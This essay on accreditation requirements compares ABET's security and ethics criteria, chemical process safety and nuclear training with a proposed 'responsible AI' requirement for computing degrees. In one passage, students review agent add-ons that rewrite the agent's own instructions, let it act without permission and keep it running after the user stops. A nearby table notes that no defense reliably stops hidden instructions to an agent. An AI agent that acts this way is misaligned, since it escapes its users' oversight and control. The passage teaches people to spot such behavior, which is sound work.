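Programmers have to avoid some security flaws while writing ordinary code. The C language, which many computer systems courses use, includes functions that copy text without checking whether it fits in the space reserved for it. An attacker can use the overflow to take control of a program. *How Secure Are Our Computer Systems Courses?* (Almansoori and colleagues, 2020) found that students in such courses often use unsafe functions, according to the summary in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026). A companion study found that the textbooks rarely warn about them. So students can pick up insecure habits in a required course and learn why they are dangerous only if they later take a security course. The 2020 study appeared too soon after 2019 to show whether ABET's requirement helped.

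Alena Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn tested whether programmers protect passwords without being asked. A well-built website adds a random value to each password and stores the output of a slow, one-way calculation instead of the password itself, so a thief who copies the database cannot easily recover the originals. The researchers had 40 computer science students program user registration for a social network and told only half of them to store the passwords securely.

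Of the 20 students who received the instruction, 14 attempted a secure solution. Of the 20 who did not, two attempted one and neither succeeded. Participants commonly told the researchers that they would have stored passwords securely if they had been writing for a company. So in 2019 the team hired 43 freelance developers online for a similar task, and most also neglected secure storage unless the client asked for it. In a 2020 follow-up, developers employed at German companies did better than either students or freelancers, but the instruction still made a significant difference.

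Most of the students knew enough to try, but they did not think of security as part of the job unless someone mentioned it. A course can teach security, and ABET's requirement might ensure that more graduates learn it. But an employer who puts security in the specification, or a tool that stores passwords safely by default, may do more to make graduates apply what they know. The experiments took place in Germany, so they are not direct evidence about US accreditation.

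There is little evidence on US graduates. Wen and colleagues cite a review of US cybersecurity education which found that researchers concentrate on content and tools and seldom evaluate teaching methods rigorously. Nobody appears to have compared the code of graduates from before and after 2019, or from accredited and unaccredited programs. That is a serious omission for a requirement that has been in force for seven years.

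### When AI writes the code

AI tools now write much of the code that graduates would once have written, which changes the habits they need. In an experiment at Stanford, Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues ran an experiment with 58 students and found at most a small increase in serious security flaws in the code of those using AI. The two studies used different tasks, and both used assistants from around 2022 that were far weaker than today's.

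More recent tests have mostly measured AI models working without a person. Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks in 2025 and found a known type of flaw in 45% of the results. It chose tasks with an obvious insecure solution, so 45% is not the rate for ordinary code. BaxBench, a 2025 test from researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere, asked models to build the server side of web applications. The researchers could break into about half of the programs that worked. A general reminder about security made the models' code safer but sometimes stopped the programs from working. Models have improved greatly since, so these rates may no longer hold.

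The benefit of a reminder resembles Naiakshina's result with people. If the benefit carries over to newer models, a developer must know enough to ask for secure code and to check what comes back. That takes less knowledge than writing secure code by hand, but a developer who never thinks about security will not use that knowledge.

### Specialists and ordinary developers

The federal programs were meant to increase the supply of specialists, and there is some evidence that they did. CSET found that in 2020, colleges with an NSA designation awarded 40% of all US bachelor's degrees but 50% of those in cybersecurity and related fields. The number of these degrees they awarded each year more than tripled between 2010 and 2020.

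Both figures probably overstate the program's effect. A college needs a security program before it can earn a designation, so designated colleges would award more security degrees even if the NSA had no influence on them. The number of computing degrees of all kinds also grew about two and a half times over that decade. But the designation gave colleges a reason to build and maintain these programs, and the scholarships paid some students to enter them.

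In a 2025 survey by ISC2, an association of security professionals, 63% of respondents said their organization was still short of security staff, down from 68% a year earlier. In a 2026 ISC2 survey, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level workers in the past year, and 12% said it had increased it. If that need keeps falling, a program that trains beginners for government work could lose some of its purpose.

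| Lever | Supply of specialists | Habits of ordinary developers |
|---|---|---|
| ABET's security line for all computing degrees | Little direct effect | Put security in the curriculum on paper; effect on their code unknown |
| ABET's criteria for cybersecurity degrees | Set the content of accredited degrees | None |
| NSA designation | Probably helped colleges build programs | Slightly clearer coverage in some computer science degrees |
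| CyberCorps scholarships | A few thousand graduates committed to government work | None intended |

The clearest gains in software security came from changing tools. Google began writing new parts of Android, its phone operating system, in languages that prevent most memory errors, such as those caused by C's unsafe functions. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Programmers had to learn the new languages, but Google did not have to rely on each of them to remember what college had taught them about avoiding these errors.

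Industry-wide totals are harder to interpret. The number of newly found software flaws in public records rose from about 17,000 in 2019 to about 40,000 in 2024, but the amount of software and the number of people looking for flaws also grew. Neither trend can be traced to the security teaching that ABET required.

### How far the comparison holds

ABET's latest proposal closely parallels its handling of security. It would add "responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the short list of topics that includes security, again without minimum hours or an outcome that names it. If departments respond as they did to security, some will add a course, others will spread the topic across several courses, and many catalogs will not mention it.

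Security had a large advantage over AI safety because professors knew what to teach. By 2019 they could show students a standard way to keep commands entered in a web form from running, and a grader could check whether the code used it. Only some AI safety topics have similar methods.

| AI safety topic | Nearest security practice | State of the AI method |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous behavior | Attacking a system with permission to find its flaws | Students can learn to run tests, but experts disagree about what a clean result proves |
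| Robustness | Checking inputs before using them | Partial defenses; none reliably stops hidden instructions to an agent |
| Oversight of autonomous agents | Giving each program only the access it needs, and logging its actions | Much of the security practice carries over |
| Incident reporting | Shared public records of software flaws | Students can learn to write a report; shared channels are less developed |

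In spring 2026, Wen and colleagues tried teaching 22 students at the University of Washington Tacoma to oversee AI agents. Students examined three "skills", add-ons that give an agent new instructions. One saved its reminders into its own instructions, one let the agent act without asking permission, and one kept the agent running after the user had finished work. Each included a harmless script, so students who checked only the code would have found nothing wrong. They had to approve each skill, require changes or reject it, then run a security scanner and reconsider.

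The instructors observed that students needed help looking beyond the code and considering what they would be allowing the agent to do. Afterward, the 11 students who answered the surveys were more confident that they could judge such skills. This is weak evidence of learning, since there was no comparison group and the researchers cite work showing that people overrate their security awareness. But the exercise takes only two class sessions and shows that a security instructor can teach part of AI safety now, with familiar methods.

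Security methods usually assume an attacker, so they only partly cover the damage an agent does by mistake. Limiting the agent's access helps in both cases, but a student trained only to look for intruders may not think to test what the agent does when no one intends harm.

The NSA had been supporting specialist programs for 20 years before ABET's cybersecurity requirement took effect, which gave colleges time to develop courses and hire people to teach them. Far fewer teachers would be available for an AI safety requirement in ABET's criteria. Following the cybersecurity precedent would mean funding specialist programs before adding the requirement. The CyberAI programs could serve that purpose if more colleges chose "Security of AI" and its units covered accidents as well as attacks.

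Researchers could use Naiakshina's method to test whether such teaching works, by asking graduating students to set up an agent that manages a company's email and mentioning safety to only half of them. If only the reminded group limited the agent's permissions, the students would have the knowledge but lack the habit. In that case, another lecture would probably help less than a workplace rule that nobody may start an agent until someone has checked its permissions.

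## What the 2000 reform of engineering accreditation changed

Engineering has the kind of before-and-after evidence that computing lacks for security. In the late 1990s ABET rewrote its engineering standards to make ethics more prominent, then paid for a large survey of graduates from before and after the change. Courses changed, and the later graduates rated themselves as better prepared in every area surveyed, including ethics. But researchers who tested engineering students on ethics, or followed their views through college, found small gains, no gains or a decline.

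### From courses to outcomes

For most of the second half of the twentieth century, ABET's engineering criteria specified what an accredited program had to teach, who taught it and in what facilities. By the early 1990s, employers complained that graduates lacked the skills they needed, and professors complained that the rigid criteria got in the way of new courses. According to ABET's *Sustaining the Change* (2004), industry, universities and government agreed that engineering education had to change. ABET held workshops, partly funded by the NSF and companies, and its board approved Engineering Criteria 2000 (EC2000) in 1996. Programs due for review from 1998 to 2000 could choose the old or new criteria, and the new ones became compulsory in 2001.

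EC2000 listed 11 things that graduates should know or be able to do, lettered (a) to (k). They included designing a system to meet a need, working in teams with people from other fields, and communicating effectively. Each program had to assess its graduates on all 11, as computing programs now do with their own outcomes. ABET still required every program to include a year of mathematics and basic science and a year and a half of engineering topics.

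Outcome (f) was "an understanding of professional and ethical responsibility." ABET did not set minimum hours for it or say how well graduates had to meet it. A program could offer portfolios, exam results, or surveys of alumni and employers as evidence. Students also had to complete a major design project that took account of "most of" eight considerations. Ethics was one and health and safety another, so a project could leave out either.

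ABET first asked programs for some attention to ethics in the early 1980s, but many never addressed the subject in substance, according to Bothwell and McGuire's *Ethics in Engineering Curricula* (2006). Martin, who co-chairs the ethics group of the European Society for Engineering Education, says the older criteria mentioned ethics only in passing. Electronic Design's *Should Engineering Students Take Ethics?* cites surveys in which nearly 70% of accredited institutions had no ethics-related course required of all students.

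### What the Penn State evaluation found

In 2002 ABET commissioned researchers at Pennsylvania State University to find out whether the reform was working. In *Engineering Change*, Lattuca, Terenzini and Volkwein (2006) studied 203 programs in seven engineering fields at 40 institutions. They compared students who graduated in 1994, before the reform, with those who graduated in 2004. They heard from 5,494 of the 1994 graduates and 4,330 of the 2004 graduates, roughly a third to two fifths of those they contacted. They also surveyed 1,243 professors, 147 program heads and 1,622 employers, and interviewed 39 deans by telephone.

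After the reform, at least three quarters of the program heads reported more emphasis on communication, teamwork, modern engineering tools and design. Between half and two thirds of the professors had increased their use of methods such as group work, design projects and case studies in a course they taught regularly. The emphasis on ethics increased less. In Volkwein, Lattuca and colleagues (2007), *Measuring the Impact of Professional Accreditation on Student Experiences and Learning Outcomes*, program heads rated the change in emphasis on professionalism and societal issues at about 3.9, on a scale where 3 meant no change, compared with about 4.1 for communication and 4.2 for project skills.

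Among program heads, 70% said ABET had a moderate or strong influence on changes to the curriculum. Only 28% of professors said so about their own courses, and 82% credited themselves with the changes. After adjusting for other influences, the researchers still found a link between ABET and every kind of course change that professors reported.

The researchers then asked graduates to rate their abilities at graduation from 1 ("no ability") to 5 ("high ability"). The researchers adjusted the average ratings for differences in students' backgrounds and institutions.

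| Ability | 1994 graduates | 2004 graduates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding societal and global issues | 2.95 | 3.65 | 0.70 |
| Applying engineering skills | 3.56 | 3.95 | 0.39 |
| Working in groups | 3.83 | 4.22 | 0.39 |
| Ethics and professionalism | 3.66 | 4.04 | 0.38 |
| Communication | 3.74 | 3.97 | 0.23 |
| Design and problem solving | 3.67 | 3.89 | 0.22 |
| Experimental skills | 3.73 | 3.91 | 0.18 |
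| Lifelong learning | 3.40 | 3.49 | 0.09 |
| Applying mathematics and science | 4.02 | 4.07 | 0.05 |

All nine gains were statistically significant. The gain for ethics was 0.46 standard deviations, so the average 2004 graduate rated their grasp of ethics higher than about 68% of the 1994 graduates rated theirs. The graduates reported no decline in mathematics or science, although some professors had feared that teaching these professional skills would weaken both.

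Employers saw less improvement. They noticed modest gains in teamwork, communication and the ability to learn, no change in technical skills, and a slight decline in problem solving. Barely half thought new graduates adequately understood the organizational, cultural and environmental setting of their work, and on balance employers thought this understanding had declined over the previous decade. This is awkward for the evaluation, because no other question put to employers was closer to the ability on which graduates reported their largest gain. The survey did not ask employers to rate new graduates' ethics separately.

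### Why the gains are hard to credit to ABET

College officials welcomed the results. The minutes of Indiana University's *Program Review and Assessment Committee* (2006) describe the evaluation as the first large study to show clearly that assessing outcomes improves learning, but the graduates' ratings are not strong enough evidence for that conclusion.

The 2004 graduates rated their abilities as they finished their degrees, while the 1994 graduates had to recall theirs from ten years earlier. Engineers with a decade of experience may well look back and think they knew very little about ethics or society at 22, which would make the 2004 class look better even if nothing had changed. The researchers cite studies in which self-ratings correlate fairly well with test scores, at 0.5 to 0.7, but those tests cover general academic subjects, not ethics. They had planned to check the ratings against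 scores on the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, a national exam that engineers take toward a license, but could not get permission to use the scores.

The evaluation also lacked a comparison group of programs that the reform did not affect, because ABET accredited 96% of US engineering programs. The nearest substitute was 48 "late" programs that had chosen the old criteria for their reviews in 1998 to 2000, and so would not face the new ones until 2004 to 2006. The 2004 graduates of early, on-time and late programs gave very similar answers, although Volkwein and colleagues had expected the late programs to lag behind. Only six of 51 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and three of the six favored the late programs. Students in late programs rated their grasp of ethics slightly higher than students in on-time programs did.

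Volkwein and colleagues think the late programs caught up because they knew a review was coming. This is plausible, since the 1994 graduates of those programs had given the lowest ratings on 14 of 17 measures. But the same pattern would appear if something else was changing all engineering programs at once, such as pressure from employers or the NSF's large grants for engineering teaching in the 1990s. The researchers accept that EC2000 was not the only cause. The evaluation is fairly good evidence that courses changed and that ABET helped change them, but much weaker evidence that graduates became more able.

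### Whether more ethics content raised exam scores

Brock Barry obtained the kind of exam data that the Penn State team had been refused. His Purdue University dissertation under Matthew Ohland, *Methods of incorporating understanding of professional and ethical responsibility in the engineering curriculum*, covered 23 programs at nine public universities in the Southeast. He read 49 self-studies the programs had written for ABET and interviewed program representatives to establish how much ethics and professionalism each program had required between 1996 and 2005. He compared those amounts with nearly 10,000 students' scores on the ethics section of the Fundamentals of Engineering exam. Because strong students do well on every section, he measured each student's ethics score against their result on the whole exam.

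The amount of required content was statistically but not consistently related to the scores. Programs that required more did not always do better than those that required less.

Barry and Whitener (2011), in *How do Civil, Electrical, and Mechanical Engineering Students Compare?*, reanalyzed the data using unadjusted ethics scores. The number of required courses was not statistically significant (p = 0.076) and alone explained about 0.03% of the variation in scores. It became significant after they adjusted for scores on the rest of the exam, but its effect was still tiny. All the factors they examined, including university, major and exam date, together explained 7.9% of the variation. Exam date mattered most, which could reflect changes in the exam as well as in teaching.

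The result is limited because a short set of multiple-choice questions cannot show how an engineer would act, and because the exam takers were not typical engineering students. More than half were civil engineers, who are the most likely to want a license. Accredited programs had to address ethics in some way, so Barry was mostly comparing more ethics teaching with less and could not show what would have happened with none. He did show that adding another required course is a poor way to raise scores.

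### Whether students went on caring about the public

Engineering codes require engineers to put public safety first, but an exam cannot show whether students want to do so. The sociologist Erin Cech surveyed students who entered engineering programs in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Olin College and Smith College, repeating the survey every year for four years. The ethics outcome was already compulsory for accreditation when these students enrolled.

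In *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) reported how 245 students rated the importance of various things to a successful career, on a scale of 1 to 5. Between the first and third years, the average for "professional and ethical responsibilities" fell from 4.31 to 4.19. The averages fell much further for understanding the consequences of technology, from 4.39 to 3.94, and for understanding how people use machines, from 4.28 to 3.55. Of the three, the rating fell least for the one that ABET's outcome names, and more for the two that matter more for preventing accidents.

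The students also thought their programs emphasized ethics, policy and broad education less than technical subjects. Those who saw more emphasis on ethics in their first year lost less of their concern for society by their fourth. Cech calls this effect causal, but her data don't establish that. She measured a program's emphasis by asking its students, and students who already care about ethics may notice that emphasis more.

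In a later article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), Cech found the same decline among 326 students. Concern did not recover among those who took engineering jobs, according to UNC Charlotte's summary of the article.

A newer study did not find the decline. Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, surveyed students in their first, third and fourth years. They reused Cech's scale of social consciousness, which runs from 1 to 4 and averages how much students care about improving society, helping others, being active in their community and promoting racial understanding.

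| | Cech | Howland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 326 | 278 |
| Entered college | 2003 | 2015 |
| Institutions | Four in Massachusetts | Arizona State, Brigham Young, Colorado School of Mines, Purdue |
| First-year average | 2.94 | 2.97 |
| Fourth-year average | 2.74 | 2.95 |

The difference may come from the colleges, the period or both. More than half of Cech's students were at MIT, and their average family income was about $99,000, according to Cech's slides on the article. Howland and colleagues note that their study covered the 2016 election and a national debate about race, which may have kept students' concern up. Neither study followed students in other subjects, so neither can show whether engineering courses affect concern differently from college in general.

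Howland and colleagues also tested what students knew about engineering ethics. The 226 who answered all three surveys got an average of 5.57 out of eight questions right as first-year students and 5.91 as seniors, a gain of only a third of a question, or about 0.23 standard deviations. However, by their final year more of them rejected the idea that users are entirely responsible for risky uses of new technologies. Rejecting it is useful for anyone who will build AI systems. Only 30% of the original volunteers finished the study, though their initial scores were similar to those of the students who dropped out.

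Howland and colleagues review an earlier study that surveyed 3,914 engineering students at 18 institutions, then surveyed 450 of them again two years later. These 450 students had improved in moral reasoning and volunteered more, but they knew no more about engineering ethics and were more likely to cheat.

The next large test is under way. *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern in a University System* (Wilson and Bowen, 2025) describes a plan to repeat Cech's questions each year from fall 2025 at five California State University campuses, where students are much less wealthy than those Cech surveyed. Students who started in fall 2025 will graduate in 2029 at the earliest.

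### What this implies for "responsible AI"

"Responsible AI" is as broad a phrase as "professional and ethical responsibility," and departments would also decide for themselves what it means. If they respond as engineering departments did, most will add some material, and graduates will say they understand responsible AI better than earlier graduates did. Those self-reports would not show that graduates can tell when an AI agent has too many permissions.

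Some of EC2000's larger gains were in teamwork and the use of engineering tools, skills that students practice in projects and employers value. Safety testing could become a similar skill if students had to test working systems. A lecture on principles is closer to the ethics teaching Barry studied, where the amount of teaching made little difference to exam takers.

Computing students may not respond as engineering students did. *Social Responsibility Attitudes Among Undergraduate Computer Science Students* notes that computing students usually start courses in their major in the first semester, while engineering students often wait until the second year or later. That gives computing departments more time to teach safety in technical courses. But engineering students can learn from famous disasters, which make the results of a careless decision easy to picture. Computing instructors may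 have to work harder to find cases that students will remember.

### Was ethics just taught badly?

A supporter of broad requirements could answer that the ethics outcome was sound but the teaching was poor. Several findings support this. Barry suggests that the quality of instruction matters more than the number of courses, and advises programs to have excellent teachers teach ethics. In the Penn State survey, clear instruction, contact with instructors and active learning had the strongest influence on how able graduates felt in all nine areas. The research ethics course at the University of Oklahoma, which used cases and role play, produced much larger gains than ordinary courses.

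This evidence does show that ethics teaching is not useless. But Barry inferred that quality matters from the weak effect of quantity, without measuring how well anyone taught. More intensive teaching has not worked reliably either. Howland and colleagues cite a study in which neither a full semester of ethics nor a shorter module significantly improved engineering students' scores on the Defining Issues Test. In another study, a graduate course raised scores on a test of engineering ethics but not on the more general Defining Issues Test. Students may improve mainly at the kind of judgment they practice. If so, a course that aims at safer AI agents should have students work with agents.

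The objection also leaves out that a requirement is partly to blame for weak teaching if it lets weak teaching pass. A department could meet outcome (f) with either a demanding course or a few lectures, and the outcome gave it no reason to prefer the course. Barry urges ABET to give programs detailed feedback on every outcome, because without it they cannot tell whether what they teach is enough.

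ABET has since made the ethics outcome more demanding. Its current engineering criteria have seven outcomes instead of 11, and one requires graduates to be able to "recognize ethical and professional responsibilities in engineering situations and make informed judgments." A critic in ASEE Prism's *ABET Changes* complained that this packs too much into one outcome and that assessing it would take an upper-level course in engineering ethics. The complaint about the burden is fair, but supporters of better teaching would want such a course. The new wording took effect in 2019, just as Howland's students were finishing, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of graduates from before and after the change. ABET has been more specific elsewhere. For example, it told chemical engineering programs to teach the hazards of chemical processes.

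Computing offers a chance to measure students before and after a new requirement takes effect. The Penn State researchers began after the engineering reform and had to rely on people's memories. ABET's AI criteria cannot affect reviews before fall 2027, so a researcher could still give graduating students a practical safety test in spring 2027 and repeat it with later classes. Most colleges that award computing degrees have no ABET-accredited computing degree, so their students could serve as the comparison group that engineering lacked. These colleges differ from accredited ones in other ways, but the researcher could compare changes in scores rather than the scores themselves. Recording how each department taught the material, as well as how many hours it spent, would help show whether a poor result came from the requirement or the teaching.

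## Safety training after accidents in chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Unlike ABET's ethics outcome for engineers, two other US requirements named a particular danger, and each followed an accident. After a 2007 explosion in Florida, ABET told chemical engineering departments to teach the hazards of chemical processes. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear power companies set up accreditation for their own training, and federal regulators later made such training compulsory. Teaching changed in both fields, and nuclear plants came to run much better, but so much else changed at the same time that nobody can say how much the training contributed.

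### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a 12-person company in Jacksonville, made a gasoline additive in a single 2,450-gallon reactor. In the first step, melted sodium reacted with an organic liquid and gave off heat, which the operator removed by running city water into a jacket around the reactor. On December 19, 2007, the cooling failed during the company's 175th batch. The mixture grew hot enough for the sodium to react with the solvent too. This second reaction released heat much faster, and the reactor burst. The blast killed four employees, including a co-owner, and injured 32 people, most of them at neighboring businesses.

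The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) that the root cause of the explosion was T2's failure to recognize that the reaction could run away. The company had tested the recipe in a one-liter reactor that needed no cooling, which was a poor guide to how a reactor thousands of times larger would behave. Three of the first ten full-size batches produced unexpected heat. T2 adjusted the recipe, and later made its batches a third larger without any documented study of the new risks. The reactor's emergency vent opened at 400 pounds per square inch. According to the CSB, a setting of 75 would probably have prevented the explosion.

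The CSB also asked what the engineers had learned in college. One owner had a degree in chemical engineering and served on his university's advisory board for that curriculum. The other was a chemist. Both had worked in the industry, but not with reactive processes. T2 had hired three more chemical engineers to run the plant, and none of its employees expected a catastrophic explosion. The CSB cited a 2006 survey by a process safety center at Texas A&M University, which found that only 11% of 180 chemical engineering departments required students to study process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. The CSB recommended that ABET and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) add awareness of reactive hazards to the requirements for bachelor's degrees.

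The report made no recommendations to regulators, although neither of the main federal programs for preventing chemical accidents covered T2's process. In 2002 the CSB had asked the two agencies responsible for these programs to cover more reactive chemicals, but neither had fully done so. Changing the curriculum may have looked more achievable than changing the regulations.

The finding about education is plausible but doesn't fully explain the accident. A good course would have taught the owners to test how the mixture behaved when it overheated. But they had already seen a runaway reaction in one batch, and a consultant had told them they needed a formal hazard study, which they apparently never carried out. Engineers who know about a hazard can still decide they cannot afford to study it, and the owners were short of money and had bought a used reactor.

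### From the accident to a criterion

According to CSB, ABET approved the new wording in October 2011 and extended it beyond the request to cover all process hazards, not only reactive ones. The requirement took effect for reviews in 2012–13, less than five years after the explosion. Computing took eleven years to go from the first urgent requests for security teaching to a compulsory criterion. The accident, its official investigation, and a recommendation addressed by name to the two bodies that could act on it probably helped chemical engineering move faster.

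The chemical engineering criterion requires students to learn to design, analyze and control processes, "including the hazards associated with these processes." Like ABET's wording on responsible AI, it sets no hours and requires no separate course. But AIChE, the lead society for these degrees, has told evaluators that hazards must be part of students' process design work, that laboratory safety training is not enough, and that departments must identify the courses that cover the subject (AIChE, 2024). Evaluators can still check the curriculum from course titles and catalog descriptions, so the checks are less strict than the guidance.

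CSAB could issue similar guidance on what counts as covering responsible AI without waiting for a new round of comments and votes. Such guidance could not contradict ABET's criteria and would bind evaluators less firmly than the criteria do.

ABET's *Proposed Changes to the Criteria* (2025) would keep the clause on hazards and add a list of required engineering topics, which includes thermodynamics and process control but not process safety.

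### What departments changed

Several groups have surveyed departments since 2006. *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) brings the results together and adds a more detailed survey.

| Year | Departments that replied | Share requiring a process safety course |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% |
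| 2023 | 95 | 44% |

The 2006 figure comes from the survey that the CSB cited. The CSB's 11% is lower because the agency counted departments that did not reply as having no requirement.

Required courses have also become longer. In 2014, 46% of required courses with known hours carried three credits, the size of a normal course, and by 2023 the share was at least 62%. That year, 22% of departments taught the subject only in a required course, 22% combined a required course with material in other courses, and 46% only spread the subject across other courses.

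The change most closely related to the T2 accident was in courses on chemical reactions. In a 2010 survey, 25% of responding departments covered reactivity hazards in these courses. In 2020, 68% of the courses covered them.

This is better evidence of changed courses than anyone has for security in computing, but it does not show how much of the change was due to ABET. The share of departments requiring a course had started to rise before the criterion took effect. Different departments answered each survey, and professors who care about safety were probably more likely to reply. More than half of the 2023 respondents taught process safety themselves.

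Departments also had a lot of help. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and AIChE set up a Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) the following year. A textbook for undergraduates appeared in 1990. In 1992 CCPS began a program for universities, Safety and Chemical Engineering Education (SAChE), which produced 70 teaching modules. Industry experts also ran workshops for professors. By the time ABET acted, the field had been preparing materials for about twenty years. Even so, *Process Safety in the Classroom*, a 2014 conference paper, described the difficulty of fitting the subject into an overloaded curriculum.

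Finding instructors remains a problem. Professors told Ford and colleagues that many instructors had never worked in industry and that few were eager to teach the course. Daniel Crowl, who co-wrote the 1990 textbook and the 2025 article, says professors made the same complaints in 1990.

Departments that taught safety only within other courses expected students to learn fewer skills, and to master them less fully, than departments with a required safety course did. This surprised Ford and colleagues, because either kind of department could set the same goals. Professors reported what they expected, not how students performed on a test, so the result does not prove that separate courses teach more. But it agrees with the research on ethics training, where separate seminars did better than material inside existing courses.

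Many students also take SAChE's short online courses. The program issued about 800 certificates in its first year, 2008–09, and CCPS (2025) counts more than 360,000 since 2015. One student can earn many certificates, and 37% of departments in the 2023 survey required none.

### Whether chemical plants became safer

No study appears to have tested whether graduates taught under the criterion cause fewer accidents or do more hazard studies. *What should every graduating chemical engineer know about process safety*, by Harding, Harding and Montagna, reports 1.4 deaths per 100,000 workers in chemical manufacturing in 2013, compared with 2.0 in all manufacturing. These rates are the easiest industry figures to find, but they do not show the criterion's effect, because they include falls and other everyday accidents and the criterion had been in force for about a year.

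A count of runaway reactions and similar accidents would be more useful. The CSB's 2002 study found 167 serious accidents of this kind in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, or about eight a year. They killed 108 people. To update that study, CSB (2023) hired researchers to survey companies about how they manage reactive hazards, but it does not appear to have published the results.

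Graduates' opinions are not much help either. In a 2021 poll of readers of AIChE's magazine, 77% thought their undergraduate education in process safety had been inadequate, but the poll did not separate recent graduates from those who had left college decades earlier.

Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because only people who graduated after 2012 could have benefited from the criterion, and they joined companies where older engineers and owners made most of the decisions. The criterion would not have required T2's owners to learn anything new.

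### How nuclear companies came to accredit their own training

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. Operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated, led by John Kemeny, recommended accredited institutions to train operators and their supervisors. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for its plants, and INPO also came to accredit training.

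The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then spent more than a decade deciding how far to rely on INPO, according to *Training and Qualification*, its own history of the policy. In 1982 Congress directed the NRC to issue regulations or guidance on training within a year. The NRC's staff proposed a binding rule in February 1984. INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, said a rule would bring most of the industry's accreditation work to a halt. The industry argued that under a rule companies would settle for the legal minimum. NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought the industry had shown in a related dispute over operators' experience that it could not yet police its members.

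The industry mostly won. In March 1985 the commission endorsed INPO's program in a policy statement and promised not to write new training rules for two years if companies kept their commitments. By early 1986 INPO had accredited 131 training programs at 31 sites. NRC staff observed INPO's visits and audited training at eight companies, and in 1987 they reported progress. They had checked whether companies trained people in the agreed way but not whether the plants had become safer.

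Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued the NRC. In 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that Congress had demanded mandatory requirements and that "nonmandatory suggestions fail to do this." NRC staff drafted a rule in 1991. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training* recounts that the commissioners unanimously rejected it as too broad and prescriptive. They asked for a rule covering only the jobs whose training INPO already accredited.

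The final rule is in NRC's *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel* (1993). It covers nine kinds of job, from electrical maintenance to chemistry technician, while separate regulations cover the licensed operators in the control room. It prescribes a method and leaves the content of lessons to each company:

1. The company analyzes what a job requires and what training its workers need.
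2. It turns those needs into learning objectives.
3. It designs and runs the training.
4. It tests whether trainees can do the work.
5. It evaluates the program and revises it, for instance when equipment changes.

A company can comply with the NRC's 1993 training rule by keeping its INPO accreditation. Every operating company already had accredited programs, so the NRC expected the rule to change nothing in them and to add no cost. The rule therefore cannot explain much of any later improvement. If training made plants safer, most of that gain came from the voluntary program the industry built in the 1980s, while the NRC was threatening to write its own rule.

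### What happens when a plant's training falls short

The accrediting board can put a training program on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC nominates some of the board's voting members from outside its own staff. INPO accredits to what it calls a standard of excellence, so losing accreditation does not by itself break the federal rule. The NRC reads INPO's report at the plant and decides whether the problems affect safety. If they do, it can inspect the training, retest the licensed operators, ask the company to justify keeping the plant open, or issue orders.

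Much of this happens out of public view. Inspectors leave a program's accreditation status out of their reports, and INPO does not publish its evaluations of plants. The NRC also normally waits until probation ends to inspect the training, unless it finds an urgent problem. While some programs were still waiting for their first accreditation, INPO's president promised to name companies that missed its deadlines and said they would suffer "considerable public embarrassment." The system that followed depends less on public embarrassment than on pressure among companies and the NRC's power over their licenses.

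### How much of the improvement came from training

US reactors became far more reliable after the 1970s. They produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Companies credit their training for some of this. Entergy runs several reactors, and one of its training managers says in the company's *Credibility, Competency, Teamwork at the Core of Nuclear Training Programs' Accreditation* that safe operation is "directly linked" to the quality of training.

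But much else changed in the same years. After Three Mile Island, the NRC made companies improve their instruments, control rooms and emergency procedures, and it stationed inspectors at every plant. INPO began to rate whole plants, and the industry's mutual insurer later used those ratings in setting premiums, so plants with poor ratings paid more. Many plants got full-scale simulators of their own control rooms, which improved training but were also expensive new equipment. In the 1990s some states opened their electricity markets to competition, and larger companies bought up plants. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram later linked deregulation and consolidation to a 10% rise in plants' operating performance, mainly from shorter outages.

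The NRC's way of monitoring training makes it harder to separate the effect of training from these other causes. It mainly watches how well people at a plant perform and follows INPO's accreditation. It treats a decline in performance as a possible sign of poor training, which is a sensible way to choose plants to inspect. But if good performance counts as evidence of good training, the NRC's reports cannot also show that good training caused the performance.

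Training could not make up for poor decisions by managers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's managers had put off the inspection that would have found the damage earlier, and the NRC had agreed to a delay.

### Comparing the two industries

| | Chemical engineering | Nuclear power |
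|---|---|---|
| Who is trained | Students, before their first job | Workers, for the jobs they do |
| Who sets the content | Each department, under a phrase in ABET's criteria | Each company, from an analysis of its jobs, under INPO's standards |
| How specific the requirement is | Hazards of chemical processes; no hours or list of skills | A method of training for nine kinds of job |
| Who checks | A volunteer evaluator, normally every six years | INPO teams, on a four-year cycle in 1993, with NRC staff observing some visits |
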